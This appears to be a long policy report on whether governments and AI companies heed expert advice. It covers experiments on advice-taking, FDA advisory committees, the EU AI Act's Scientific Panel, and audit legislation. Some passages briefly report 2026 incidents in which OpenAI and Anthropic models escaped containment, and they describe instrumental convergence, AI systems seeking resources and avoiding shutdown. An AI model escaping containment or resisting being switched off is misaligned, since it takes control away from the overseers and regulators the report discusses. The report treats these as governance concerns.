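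| Axon's ethics board, 2022 | Twelve members, mostly outsiders | Yes on the police trial | Only after members resigned | Yes, Axon paused the project |
| OpenAI's safety committee, 2024 | Mostly insiders at first | Partly, training continued during its review | OpenAI promised an update on what it adopted | OpenAI gave it power to delay launches |
| Meta's advisory group, 2024 | Four technology entrepreneurs and investors | Not known | Not known | Not known |
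| OpenAI's well-being council, 2025 | Eight specialists, mainly in mental health and technology | After the announcement but before launch; access to facts unclear | Only in general terms, after a leak | Yes, but probably more because of investors and technical problems |
| Mathematicians' group, 2026 | Nine academics, most of them mathematicians | Before the October release; access unclear | Yes, OpenAI said it drew on the advice | Partly, OpenAI disclosed more but not all they wanted |
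| Embedded evaluators and accord auditors, 2026 | Outside testing or auditing organisations | Promised | Depends on their right to publish | Too early to tell |

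## How decision-makers treat advice in experiments and interviews

When a company ignores its advisers, outsiders can rarely tell whether its leader did not want advice, misunderstood it, or agreed with it and then did nothing. Experiments can help separate these explanations because the researchers control who hears what. Hardly any of these experiments are about AI, so they apply to AI ministers and chief executives only by analogy.

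### What Brazilian mayors would pay for a finding

Politicians can say they value research without giving anything up for it, so *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Brazilian officials would trade lottery tickets for research findings. The experiment took place at conferences in 2017 and 2018 with 764 officials from 579 municipalities, almost half of them mayors. Each official received 100 tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States, and could give up some of them to learn how much a programme for young children had improved test scores in a randomised trial.

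Each official stated the most tickets she would pay to see a result, and a computer then drew a price at random. If the price was within her limit, she paid it and saw the result. She did best to state her true limit, because a lower figure might make her miss a result at a price she would have accepted, and a higher one might make her pay more than the result was worth to her. The price was zero for 80% to 90% of participants, so the researchers could see how nearly everyone reacted to a result, including those with little interest in it.

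The officials offered 45 tickets on average, worth about $36 based on how some of them traded tickets for gift cards, and 99% offered something. They offered about 9% more for trials with large samples, but no more for trials in Colombia or Jamaica than for American trials. Mayors in their last permitted term offered no less than mayors who could run again, so hope of re-election does not seem to explain the interest. The amounts are hard to interpret because officials were spending tickets they had just been given, not their town's budget, and some may have wanted to look curious, although they answered privately on tablets.

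Officials also changed their minds, though not completely. On average, their estimate of what the programme would do in their own town followed roughly this rule:

new estimate = 0.68 × old estimate + 0.32 × trial result.

On average, an official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations (about what two extra years of high school bring in Brazil) would lower her estimate to about 0.3 after reading about a trial that found 0.1. Few officials matched this average. About 28% did not change their estimate, and 15% moved away from the trial's result. Rounding probably explains part of this, since they could answer only in steps of 0.1.

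A separate experiment tested whether information changes policy. Hjort and his co-authors randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors due at a convention in late 2016 to a 45-minute session on trials in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether their town sent reminders. In the group without invitations, 32% did. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points, which is an effect of about four points when averaged over everyone invited.

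This is a large effect for a 45-minute session, but if 68% of the towns whose mayors attended would otherwise have sent no reminders, the session changed policy in only about one in seven of that 68%. It is also uncertain whether the evidence persuaded these mayors. Some may have just learned that reminders exist, and Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. If so, mayors were trusting the speaker more than the trials, and a biased speaker might have persuaded them just as easily.

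### Good news and false precision

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked more closely at how people interpret results. They recruited 400 people, mostly at the workshops and offices of two development banks. About a fifth were government officials, generally mid-ranking, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Each participant estimated how likely different effects of a programme on school enrolment were, saw invented results, and then estimated again. The experiment randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the participant had expected, and whether they were shown with wide margins of error, narrow ones or none.

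Officials started out expecting larger effects than researchers did, and they were more certain, although they knew less about the programmes. Participants as a whole gave more weight to good news than to bad. The difference was 17 percentage points in one analysis. In another, which left out people with unusual responses, it was only 8 points and could have been due to chance. There was weaker evidence that participants paid too little attention to margins of error, though they did take some account of them. In a task with real money, they gave a programme 8.4 percentage points less of the money when its results were imprecise.

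These biases are small for one study but can build up over several. Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant who reads six studies of a programme. The participant would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while someone who weighed the same evidence correctly would expect 4.1. The participant's range of likely values would also be about a third too narrow.

Hjort and his co-authors found no preference for good news among Brazilian officials. The two estimates are close enough that chance could explain the difference. If the preference is real, a panel that calls an AI system safe may influence a minister more than an equally well-supported warning would. Replacing the minister with a researcher might not help, because Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between the groups. Changing the presentation might help, because people responded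 more sensibly to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. A panel could write "we tested this on 40 patients" in its summary and put the confidence interval in the appendix.

### Why cities drop changes that work

Even a leader who wants evidence and understands it may not act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The trials tested versions of a letter, email or similar message, such as a simplified demand for an unpaid traffic fine. In 21 trials the city altered a message it already sent, and in the other 52 it had sent nothing similar before. The cities were well placed to use the results, since they had chosen the topics, their staff had helped to design the messages and clear them with lawyers, and the consultants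 explained the results in a few non-technical pages. Yet the cities adopted the tested change after only 27% of the trials.

| Feature of the trial | Share of changes adopted |
|---|---|
| The change seemed to make things worse | 25% |
| It seemed to help, but this could be chance | 25% |
| It helped, and chance is an unlikely explanation | 30% |
| The city employee who worked on it had left | 19% |
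| That employee was still there | 33% |
| The city had not sent such a message before | 12% |
| The city already sent the message and altered it | 67% |

The strength of the evidence made very little difference. Whether the city already sent the message mattered most. Academics and members of similar units had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points between altered existing messages and new ones, but the actual gap was 55 points.

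DellaVigna and his co-authors blame organisational inertia. Someone already has the job of sending an existing letter, so adopting better wording takes little effort. A new letter needs staff and a place in the routine, and cities that did not adopt one generally sent nothing. Cost is a poor explanation because the gap in adoption between existing and new letters was similar for emails, which are almost free to send. The gap also appeared within the same city, so it did not arise only because better-run cities had more existing letters.

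The researchers then asked city employees what would most help them adopt successful changes. Having decision-makers prioritize the changes came ahead of money, staffing and training. Stronger evidence and reminders came last. The employees may have preferred to blame their bosses, but their answers fit the trial records.

DellaVigna and colleagues found some support for this when they reanalysed the data on Brazilian mayors. They estimated that evidence was more persuasive in towns that already sent taxpayers some message, although they note that another model could explain the same pattern. A panel might therefore do better to recommend a change to a launch review that a company already holds than to propose a new procedure, even if the evidence for the new procedure is stronger.

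### Power and advice

Laboratory researchers measure how much people use advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone guesses that a stranger weighs 150 pounds, hears an adviser say 170 and settles on 155, they have moved 5 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight they gave it is 0.25. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice, and one means adopting it completely. Most people give too much weight to their own first guess.

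In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), See, Morrison and colleagues tested whether power makes people less open to advice. They surveyed 208 people, most of them still working, who were about to start business school. These people rated their own power at work, and about four co-workers per person rated how open that person was to advice. Those with more power took slightly less advice. Someone one standard deviation higher in power was 0.12 standard deviations lower in advice-taking, after adjusting for gender, time spent working together and how good a leader the co-workers thought the person was. Without these adjustments, the correlation was −0.09, which could be due to chance.

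The link was stronger among 63 students who guessed the tuition fees of seven universities and then saw another student's answers, which were correct to the nearest hundred dollars. On average, students moved their guesses 45% of the way towards these answers, but those who felt more powerful in their daily lives moved less, with a standardised effect of −0.32. In both groups, people who felt powerful were surer of their own judgement, and this confidence explained much of the link. See and colleagues also manipulated power in two experiments, and in one of them the participants with more power ended up less accurate.

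Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, tested whether expert advisers could overcome this. Students first wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them. They then revised their guesses about people's weights or the value of coins in a jar after seeing an adviser's.

| Task and adviser | Advice ignored after recalling having power | Advice ignored after recalling lacking it |
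|---|---|---|
| Weights, randomly chosen adviser (107 students) | 66% | 26% |
| Coins, adviser without practice (132 students) | 68% | 23% |
| Coins, adviser with practice | 76% | 9% |
| Weights, average adviser (199 students) | 53% | 31% |
| Weights, adviser in the top 5% | 56% | 7% |

Students who had recalled lacking power listened more to better advisers, but students who had recalled having power did not. Those who had recalled having power also reported feeling more competitive when the adviser was an expert, as if the advice challenged their standing. In a fourth experiment, when Tost and colleagues encouraged powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their advisers, the participants gave experts' advice more weight than novices'.

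Ignoring advice is expensive even when the adviser is no better than the person deciding. Suppose both make independent errors of the same typical size. Someone who gives advice a weight of w has an expected squared error of

(1 − w)² + w²

times what it would be without advice. In the coin experiment the average weight was 0.14 after recalling power and 0.63 after recalling a lack of it. Someone who always used a weight of 0.14 would cut the squared error by 24%, while a weight of 0.63 would cut it by 47%. The best weight, 0.5, cuts it by half.

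There are reasons to be cautious about the results in the table. A few sentences of writing had a surprisingly large effect, given how small the difference is between powerful and less powerful people at work. Harvard also revoked the tenure of one of the authors, Francesca Gino, in 2025 after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in other papers. She denies it, and Harvard did not investigate this paper, but the case makes an independent replication more important. See and her co-authors provide only a partial one. They found the same direction of effect with different tasks, but their figures for people at work are much less dramatic.

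In the workplace survey, co-workers who rated someone as a better leader also tended to rate that person as taking more advice (a correlation of 0.57). This is probably partly because people rate colleagues they like highly on everything. Still, chief executives who fear that asking for advice will make them look weak may be wrong about how their colleagues see it.

### Chief executives in trouble

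*Getting By with the Advice of Their Friends* (2003), by Michael McDonald and James Westphal, combined a large survey about whom chief executives consulted with records of their companies' performance and strategy. When results were poor, chief executives sought more advice from friends at other companies and people with similar backgrounds, and less from acquaintances and people unlike themselves. Their companies were then less likely to change strategy, and later performance also seemed to suffer.

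This fits the prediction that leaders pick advisers whose aims are close to theirs, and it suggests that they do so most when their companies are doing badly, which is when it is riskiest. But McDonald and Westphal could not randomly assign companies to do badly. Acquaintances may avoid a failing executive, so part of the change may come from a shortage of willing advisers.

*Getting Them to Think Outside the Circle* (2008), a later study by the same two researchers with Poonam Khanna, found that chief executives consulted people with different perspectives more when their boards monitored them closely or when their own money depended more on the company's success. But monitoring helps the public only if the board cares about harm to people outside the company, and paying executives in shares does nothing to ensure that.

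### What people who work on AI report

Interviews get closer to AI, but they record what people believe about influence instead of measuring it. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture in the United States. These were the channels of industry influence that the experts named most often:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
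|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems officials discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Status: officials defer to people with prestige | 7 |
| Media capture: influence over coverage | 7 |

Seventeen people are too few for the list's exact order to matter, and critics of industry may have been more willing to talk about capture. The list is useful mainly because several of these channels leave little trace in public records. Tran and colleagues found little sign of capture in written comments on AI, but a company that has already persuaded officials which problems matter has less need to write a persuasive comment. Status could also undermine a balanced panel, because a minister in awe of one famous founder may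 give little weight to the other members' arguments.

Experts in two surveys broadly supported outside audits of AI models. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues contacted 92 specialists from leading AI laboratories, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Ninety-eight percent of respondents agreed that laboratories developing very advanced AI should let third parties audit their models. In a later survey of 76 experts in fields ranging from AI safety to discrimination, led by Risto Uuk (2024), outside audits before release were again among the measures with the broadest support.

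The 98% agreement partly reflects who was asked, since people who specialise in AI safety are likely to favour safety measures. It is also much easier to approve of audits in general than to give an auditor the power to delay a launch. But some respondents worked for the companies, which makes it less likely that companies consulted narrowly because nobody told them outside review was a good idea.

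Ordinary companies that buy AI have a more basic problem, which is that many of their boards know little about it. Deloitte's *Governance of AI* (2025), a survey of 695 directors and executives in 56 countries, found that about two thirds thought their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI. Almost a third said AI was not on the board's agenda at all. Both figures had improved since the previous edition. A board that knows little about AI is likely to depend on the company's own technology managers, who may have proposed the project it is supposed to question. It may also be unable to judge whether a confident outside adviser is any good.

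### Wanting advice and being able to use it

The evidence suggests that at least some leaders are interested in advice. Nearly all the Brazilian officials gave up something to see a result, and more than a third of the invited mayors chose the research session over other sessions or a chance to meet fellow politicians. Hjort and his co-authors suggest that officials had not already looked up the research because they did not know where to look, could not read the language or struggled with academic writing. Bringing officials a clear summary can fix these supply problems cheaply.

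Good advice is harder to find in AI, because even specialists may not know the relevant research. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. A minister who asks a distinguished machine-learning professor about losing control of AI systems may get an answer from someone who has never studied the problem. To choose advisers by what they have worked on, she needs to know something about the field already.

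Outsiders can't easily tell whether leaders neglect advice because they lack time or because they lack interest. The American cities had paid to run their trials, so they presumably cared about the results, but nobody with authority made adoption a priority. Leaders who want advice can still waste it if they give no one the job of acting on it. For an AI company, a practical test is whether a named employee has to act on a panel's report by a set date.

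Trust may have helped in Brazil, where the invitation came from the mayors' own national association. Hjort and his co-authors could not tell whether a think tank or a newspaper would have been as convincing. AI companies and their critics have no equivalent association that both trust. Judging by the experiments on power, a leader may also resist an expert because she feels she is competing with him, even if she does not doubt his knowledge. An adviser who publicly corrects a chief executive could provoke that feeling, and might avoid it by working with her staff on a shared problem instead.

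Researchers could separate these obstacles in a company or a ministry by varying one thing at a time. They could give some teams a free, readable summary, give others the same summary with a deadline for replying, and change the name of the organisation that sent it. If only the deadline made a difference, the likely problem would be lack of time and low priority. Companies that already test small product changes on millions of users could easily run this test.

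### From mayors and students to presidents and AI companies

Brazilian mayors resemble heads of government in that voters elect them directly and they can make many decisions on their own. But a reminder letter is cheap, brings in money and has no organised opponents. A company that followed advice to hold back a frontier model would give up revenue, and a president who did so would risk falling behind a rival country. The Brazilian results are no evidence that a good briefing would persuade either of them to accept that. The mayors also heard about randomised trials with measured effects, while experts on frontier AI often have to offer judgements about events that have never happened.

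Presidents rarely read research themselves. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often rely on briefings from people like those in their sample, so their results may apply well to the staff who decide what a president sees. If those staff are biased towards good news, the president would get a slightly rosier summary. The findings on American cities probably carry over best, because every large organisation finds it easier to adjust existing routines than to create new ones.

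Students guessing the value of coins are in a very different position from leaders of governments or companies. A president has had years to get used to power, answers for the results and has staff who can insist that she listen. It is unclear whether this makes her more or less open to advice than a student who has just written about being in charge. The student's adviser also has nothing to gain from misleading anyone. When the adviser works for an AI developer, some of the discounting that looks foolish in the laboratory is sensible, as Crawford and Sobel's model implies. But a powerful person may discount all advisers equally, including the few who have no stake in the answer.

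The chief executives McDonald and Westphal studied are the closest match for the leaders of AI companies, but the largest AI developers have fast-growing revenue and have so far avoided the poor financial performance those executives faced. A public safety failure may be the nearest equivalent. After the incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators in, whereas McDonald and Westphal's executives turned to friends. The two companies' leaders could also have begun consulting a narrower group in private, and nothing they have published would show it.

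## Whether legal duties to consult change behaviour

A leader can privately stop listening to outsiders without breaking any rule, unless a law requires her to consult them. Some laws do, but they differ in how much consultation they require.

| Kind of rule | Example | Easy way round it |
|---|---|---|
| An official may ask a panel | US drug regulator's votes on new uses for existing drugs | Do not ask |
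| An official who convenes a panel must balance it and open its meetings | US Federal Advisory Committee Act | Ask people one by one |
| An official must set up or consult a panel | EU Scientific Panel on AI, US vaccine committee | Set it up late, or appoint people who agree |
| An official must give reasons | US drug regulator's reasons for not consulting on a new drug | Use a standard sentence |

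Hardly any of these rules have applied to frontier AI for long enough to show results, so most of the evidence comes from medicine.

### Balance and openness in US law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets conditions for federal officials who ask a group that includes outsiders for its collective view, but it does not oblige any official to seek advice. These officials must write a charter, announce meetings in advance, normally hold them in public and keep records that anyone can read. The Act also requires the group's members to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", as quoted in Truthout's *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr. Panel Picks*.

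Officials have several lawful ways to avoid these conditions. They can ask each expert for a personal opinion instead of a group's recommendation, or have a subcommittee do the work and report to a parent committee that meets in public. They can also fill every formal seat with officials. Critics of Vice President Dick Cheney's 2001 energy task force argued that lobbyists had in effect been members, but in 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. That ruling would probably also protect the Super Intelligence Force, which has outside participants.

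In summer 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, held two "expert panels" separate from its standing committees, one on antidepressants in pregnancy and one on hormone therapy at menopause. Medical experts criticised both as one-sided, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research non-profit, said, "It seemed they didn't want any real difference of opinion."

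#### The vaccine committee case

The most visible test of the balance rule was a dispute over vaccines. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. Its advice has unusual influence because several federal laws tie insurance coverage and a public vaccine programme to its recommendations. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, removed all 17 members and chose replacements in about two days. He called the old committee a rubber stamp for industry.

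In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments and all of the new committee's votes, as Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026) reports. His grounds, according to Your Local Epidemiologist's *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, were that the CDC had changed the vaccine schedule without the committee that Congress requires it to use, that the committee was not fairly balanced, and that the government had given no real explanation for departing from its usual process. He found that only about six of the 15 members had meaningful expertise in vaccines.

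So a court can enforce the rule, but slowly. By the time of the order, the new committee had been voting for months and the CDC had stopped recommending six childhood vaccines for everyone. The order may also not last. The committee's vice chairman, Robert Malone, called it "activist judicial intervention" and expected it to be overturned, according to BioSpace's *Kennedy’s Vaccine Policy Overhaul Stymied by Federal Judge*. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one of the appeal judges said in October he could not tell what authority the order was based on. In 2008 another appeals court refused to apply the balance rule to trade advisers because it saw no standard for deciding what balance means.

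A vaccine panel is also easier for a judge to assess than an AI panel. Murphy could compare the members' careers with a charter that requires knowledge of immunisation. A judge deciding whether an AI panel needs more members who worry about catastrophe, or more who doubt it, would have much less guidance.

#### Does the Act widen membership or discourage panels?

There is little sign that the Act widens membership when nobody sues. The president's science council has traditionally operated under it, and almost all of the members Trump has named are technology executives. A fair test would compare panels the Act covers with similar ones it does not. The government's public committee database could help, but it had been out of order for months by March 2026, according to The National Memo's *Judge Rejects RFK Jr's Unfit Vaccine Committee In Sweeping Decision*, an opinion piece by a former monitor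 of such committees.

The Act plausibly discourages some panels, since a charter, vetting and public notice take time, and an official in a hurry can phone a few people instead. But the recent fall in the number of panels has a simpler cause, the Trump administration's dismissal of hundreds of expert advisers, which was reported in NPR's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026). The Act did not prevent this, because it governs how committees work and generally lets officials close any that Congress has not required.

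### The EU's 60 experts

The EU's AI Act requires a Scientific Panel to advise the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel up to 60 members. The Commission chooses them after an open call, and they serve renewable two-year terms.

At least four fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with one to three from each of these 30 countries if suitable people apply. That leaves at most 12 seats for the rest of the world, including the United States and China, where most frontier models are developed. The Commission must also seek a range of disciplines and, as far as possible, a balance of women and men. The criteria do not require a range of views on AI's risks.

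This panel's independence rules are stricter than the UN panel's. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests and any relevant interests of close family, and the panel's secretariat must publish the declarations. Former employees of AI companies can still join, so the panel can include people who have built AI systems.

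#### From law to first meeting

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 |
| Commission adopts the panel's rules | 7 March 2025 |
| Applications open | 16 June to 14 September 2025 |
| Commission names 60 members | 1 June 2026 |
| Special meeting with Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen | 9 October 2026 |
| Second regular meeting, the first in person | 23 November 2026 |

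The EU's panel had no members until June 2026, 22 months after the Act came into force, so it could not have met before then. The UN's panel first met about six months after the General Assembly created it. Much of the difference arose after applications closed, because the Commission took more than eight months to name the members, while the UN took three and a half. Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, so the AI Office had no panel to consult about them for the first ten months. But the panel had members two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

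#### What an alert can do

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), members can send one if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. They can do so without being asked, but a majority must agree, which means 31 members when all seats are full.

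The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the developer to change it. If it does none of these, it must close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office can delay the start by asking for more information. The panel's regulation does not require the office to give reasons for closing an alert.

The AI Office has no duty to answer when the panel warns that a model is dangerous, yet it must give reasons for refusing a smaller request. With the backing of a third of its members, the panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer. If the AI Office considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate, it must tell the panel why.

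Two other rules make alerts less likely. Only the member leading a task and the two contributors may see what a developer hands over, so most members voting on an alert might have to rely on their colleagues' summary of the evidence. The Commission also pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who investigate a model on their own initiative do so unpaid, on top of their ordinary jobs.

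#### The work so far

The panel made its first visible contribution after the October meeting, when members helped the AI Office draft requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' recent escapes from control (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The companies had to describe every case in which a model had broken out of containment, say whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed since. Under the AI Act, a company that gives false answers to a formal request risks a fine.

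On 23 November the AI Office told the panel's members about its first enforcement actions and asked them to suggest topics. The members then discussed the scope of their early work on evaluations; cyber risk; manipulation and risks to society; chemical, biological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. The Commission's account mentions no alert. It comes from the body the panel advises, and it does not identify which questions to the companies came from the experts.

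#### The Advisory Forum

The Act also created an Advisory Forum, whose members come from industry, universities and civil society. The Brussels Times reports that EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do standards bodies. The forum advises on broader matters, such as technical standards, and the Commission must consult it when preparing requests for them. Having two bodies is a sensible way to handle the problem of industry advisers. Companies can use the forum to explain what a rule would cost them, while people with no current tie to a provider judge the models. The forum cannot send alerts, and the Commission does not have to respond to each of its opinions.

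### How a drug regulator treats its advisers' votes

The FDA has consulted panels about specific products for decades, so its record is the best available test of how a regulator treats expert advice. Its committees consist of doctors and scientists, along with some patient and consumer representatives. They hear evidence from the company and FDA staff. They then usually vote on a question such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, though the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

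*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched the vote in 262 of 298 cases, or 88%. One of the researchers, Aaron Kesselheim, had resigned from an FDA committee in 2021 after the agency approved an Alzheimer's drug against the committee's nearly unanimous advice, but the study relies on public minutes and decisions that others can check.

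Studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is usually stricter or more lenient than its advisers when it departs from their votes. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) found that the FDA departed from 22% of votes at meetings from 2008 to 2015 and was stricter than its advisers in three quarters of those cases. Daval and colleagues found that when the FDA departed from a vote, it more often approved a drug its advisers had rejected. Their figures for new drugs suggest that the studies differ mostly because of how long the researchers waited for the FDA to act.

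| Time of count | Not approved after a vote in favour | Approved after a vote against |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 22 of 149 | 8 of 66 |
| 30 November 2022 | 5 of 147 | 20 of 60 |

After one year, the FDA was stricter than its advisers in 73% of the decisions that departed from their advice, close to the earlier study's 75%. By the end of 2022, it was more lenient in 80% of such decisions. The FDA often delays a drug that its advisers like, then approves it, and it eventually approves a third of those they reject. Approvals after a negative vote typically came nearly two years later, by which time there may have been new evidence, so the FDA was not necessarily rejecting the advice.

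The FDA rarely consulted its advisers again before such an approval, although doing so might have been worthwhile, since the advisers evidently could change their minds. Of the eight drugs that committees voted on twice, six lost the first vote, and all six won the second.

The FDA may follow its advisers less often on safety warnings than on approvals. BioWorld reports that in the earlier study, the FDA departed from 48% of votes on safety measures, nearly always by being less strict than its advisers. Daval and colleagues found departures in only three of 26 safety votes, and in all three the FDA declined to act. Both samples are small and the studies overlap in time, so the true rate is uncertain. The shared tendency towards leniency matters more for AI than the exact rate, because an AI panel will often be asked about a product that people already use.

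#### What 88% agreement means

High agreement between the FDA and its advisers does not prove that the advisers influenced it. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have persuaded the FDA, predicted what it would do anyway, or served on committees that it had arranged to favour its own view. A later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets the pattern as partly a search for legitimacy, which is what Boswell calls symbolic use.

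The FDA's practice of adding temporary members for particular meetings provides some evidence on the third possibility. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* compares them with permanent members. At 88 meetings, half the voters were temporary. The majority vote among temporary members matched the FDA's eventual action 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for permanent members. This is consistent with the FDA picking people who agreed with it, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and temporary members may know more about the disease in question.

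#### A duty to explain that did not keep panels meeting

US law requires the FDA to send a new drug to an advisory committee before approval or write down why it did not. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, the FDA sent 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee and 59% in 2011, but only 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2021, although the duty to explain stayed the same. The FDA can meet this duty with a sentence in the approval letter, for example that the drug raised no significant safety issues, and does not need anyone else to accept the reason.

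The FDA has a weaker duty to explain its decision after a committee votes. The responsible official must record the reasons for the final decision and notify those affected, chiefly the company. The FDA also publishes its reviews of drugs it approves, so outsiders can often find out why it overruled a committee. But it does not have to reply publicly to the committee members' arguments.

FDA advisory committee meetings became rarer still under the Trump administration, and after July 2025 no committee discussed a drug application for nine months. There is only weak evidence that the FDA also became more likely to go against committee votes. It did so in three of seven cases in 2025, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024, according to the investment bank Jefferies, but at the older rate there would still be about a 9% chance of three or more in seven.

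George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, had said that such meetings were redundant and took a tremendous amount of work. McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* reports other explanations, including staff shortages, frequent changes of leadership and tighter limits on members with industry ties. Those limits may have made the committees more independent and harder to fill. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for members with a wider range of perspectives, which will help only if the agency also calls more meetings.

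#### What carries over to AI

The FDA's committees have advantages that AI panels mostly lack. A company cannot sell a new drug without approval, so it has to hand over its trial results, and delay keeps the drug off the market. An AI developer can usually release a frontier model unless somebody stops it. The FDA's committees also vote on measured trial results, while AI panels often have no such evidence. The FDA's high agreement with its drug advisers is therefore no reason to expect governments to follow AI advisers as often.

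Some lessons depend less on these differences. A regulator that can choose whether to consult a panel may do so less and less, even while following most of the advice it gets. Votes also go out of date. Developers update AI models much faster than companies change drugs, so a panel that approves one version needs the right to review the model again when the developer changes it. Daval and colleagues note that the wording of the question varied and may have influenced votes. An AI panel that can help write its own question, as the EU's members did for OpenAI and Anthropic, has some protection against loaded wording.

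### Compulsory audits

An audit law makes a developer pay an outsider to examine it, whether or not it wants advice. California's current law only requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators. Two other California bills deal with who may do the checking.

Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and developers who obtained it would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. This would give companies a reason to consult, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

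The 2025 version of Assembly Bill 1405 would have a state agency open a public register of AI auditors by January 2027. Auditors would have to enrol before doing any AI audit that state law requires, and people could report misconduct through the same system. The bill would not make any company hire an auditor, so its effect would depend on other laws.

Illinois legislators took up outside audits in Senate Bill 315, which is too recent to show whether compulsory audits change what developers do. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Assessments that frequent would cover many new models before they are outdated, which yearly audits might not.

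The best evidence that the design of a legal duty matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire their own environmental auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly chose some factories for a system that assigned them an auditor at random, paid the auditor from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. The auditors became far more truthful, and the factories then polluted less. All the factories had a legal duty to get an audit, but the duty worked much better when they could not choose or pay the auditor. Rechecking AI audits would be harder, because measuring whether a model might escape control is harder than measuring smoke.

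### The draft federal bill

Congress may override these state rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, that would override state rules on outside audits, public disclosure of risks and incident reporting. Instead, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly assess the largest developers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Companies could pay the evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind the bill covers would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

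To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Under the draft, an order would expire after 45 days unless the department proved its case again, according to Wiblin.

#### Reasons for it

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave the company's reasons in a statement, which thezvi quotes at length and disputes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that Congress should override state law only in exchange for a generally stronger and broader national standard, and that some members would not vote for a bill that left state rules untouched. States would keep their child protection and whistleblower laws and their common law on liability. He also said that the power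 to halt a model was substantial and that a court needed to guard against its abuse. Technology groups add that different rules in each state are expensive to follow.

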